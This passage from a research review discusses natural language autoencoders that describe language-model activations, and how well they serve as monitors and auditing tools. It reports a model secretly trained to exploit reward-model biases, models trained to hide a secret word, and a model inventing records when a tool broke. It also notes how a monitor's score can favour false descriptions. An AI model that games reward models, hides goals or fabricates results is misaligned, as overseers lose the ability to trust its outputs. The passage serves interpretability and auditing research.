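which matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A monitor that relied on this score would often prefer a false description in familiar words to a true one in new words.

These figures may make the NLA look worse than it is, because Denamganaï treats the NLA's original description as true. NLAs often invent details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which even a perfect judge could not rank. The study also covers only one NLA, and only claims about the conversation. But the test was generous in one way, because the score uses the real activation, which a human reader of the description never sees.

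Šekrst and Geld regard interventions as the better test, since a false account of what a state does should predict the wrong change in behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tried an intervention on Opus 4.6, using a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in this description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the scaled difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not have this effect.

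Adding a vector for "mouse" could make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt says that even numbers earn a reward, and the model usually gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, an edit that named no number, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation could still encode an instruction or a tendency instead of a belief. The original behaviour was fragile and didn't reappear in the public version of the model.

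### Descriptions that help the model itself

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions reveal things that a model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts by authors in three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The model had to name the age group, period or native language, based either on the text or only on descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen positions in it. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

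The descriptions can't contain more information about the writer than the text they come from, but they contain more that Qwen can use. The comparison doesn't show whether Qwen had already inferred the writer's native language in its activations or the verbaliser inferred it from clues there. The verbaliser could have learned to make such inferences from its warm start, which used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. Giving a copy of Qwen the same training, but with the text as input instead of the activations, would help separate these possibilities. Claude Opus 4.8 answered much better than Qwen from the text alone, so descriptions can add less for a stronger reader.

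### Which improvements worked

Bazzani and Mossing also tried several changes to the training of NLAs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Input from 28 layers instead of one | Better at detecting concepts added in an early layer, and as good or better on other tests |
| Additional input that combines activations from earlier positions | Better at naming the historical period, otherwise about the same |
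| A reward for true claims in a short final phase | Substantially more accurate claims, but less sensitive to added concepts |
| The same kind of supervision throughout training | Fewer false claims, mainly because the descriptions became vaguer |
| Reconstructing several layers instead of one | No clear benefit |

The first three changes together produced the improved NLA. The final phase lasted 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of normal training, and another language model judged the claims. When supervision lasted throughout training, descriptions drifted towards phrases like "academic event or presentation announcement", which are hard to get wrong but tell the reader little.

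Performance did not improve on two tasks, guessing the age of a blog's author and detecting the influence of a misleading hint. In the hint test, the researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They reran the last question without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the wrong answer, then checked whether a judge could tell this from the NLA's description. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

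Training beyond the first 100 rounds also made descriptions less likely to reveal a text's period or a plausible method behind a maths answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This supports the critics' view that better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean a description tells readers what they need to know.

### Separating what was read from what was guessed

A verbaliser may recover information that a linear probe misses, but it is also a full language model and can add its own conclusions. A linear probe has little capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement.

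One remedy is to test verbalisers on facts they could get only from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to examine a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of these biases. AI agents with access to an NLA discovered the hidden motive without seeing the training data, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same secretly trained model, so the study's name could have come from its own weights even if the activation contained only a hint of the topic. This hardly matters for an auditor, but it makes the result weak evidence about what the activation contained.

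Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models trained to hide a secret word, but used NLAs made for the original models, which had never learned the word. For each prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and had the NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the trained models, so the information must have come from the activations.

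They also had NLAs describe vectors that no text had produced. For the analogy "France is to Paris as Italy is to Rome", they added the activations for "Paris" and "Italy" and subtracted the one for "France". Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy, and almost none named the subtracted word. In cases where descriptions of the third word's activation alone never named the fourth word, 77–82% of descriptions of the combined vector did. The verbaliser therefore responds to the vector, but the vector may contain only "Italy" and "capital city", with the verbaliser supplying "Rome" from what it learned in training.

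It also helps to propose concepts and score them in separate steps. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) use a model to propose concepts of several words, based on the prompt and on the single words most strongly associated with the activation. They then compute a vector for each concept in a separate run and compare it with the activation, so being easy to guess doesn't raise a concept's score. With the better of two methods for finding the single words, the right concept ranked in the top ten for 54.5% of 2,400 prompts, on average over five models. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the method. Many of the failures therefore occurred because the model hadn't proposed the right concept. Swapping the concept vectors inside the model also shifted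 its answers in the expected direction.

This check is most informative when the candidates include close alternatives, such as the same description with "copyright" in place of "trademark". Otherwise, a high score may mean only that the description has the right theme.

Finally, readers need to know how often the verbaliser makes a claim when it is false. Suppose one user in ten is a doctor, and an NLA mentions a doctor in 40% of conversations with doctors and 5% of the others. In 1,000 conversations, 40 mentions would be right and 45 wrong, so a mention would more likely be false than true. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, only nine mentions would be wrong and 82% would be right. Bazzani and Mossing measured the false-alarm rate for descriptions indicating that Qwen had invented a record or a status because a tool was broken. In conversations without an invention, about 1%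 of descriptions wrongly indicated one.
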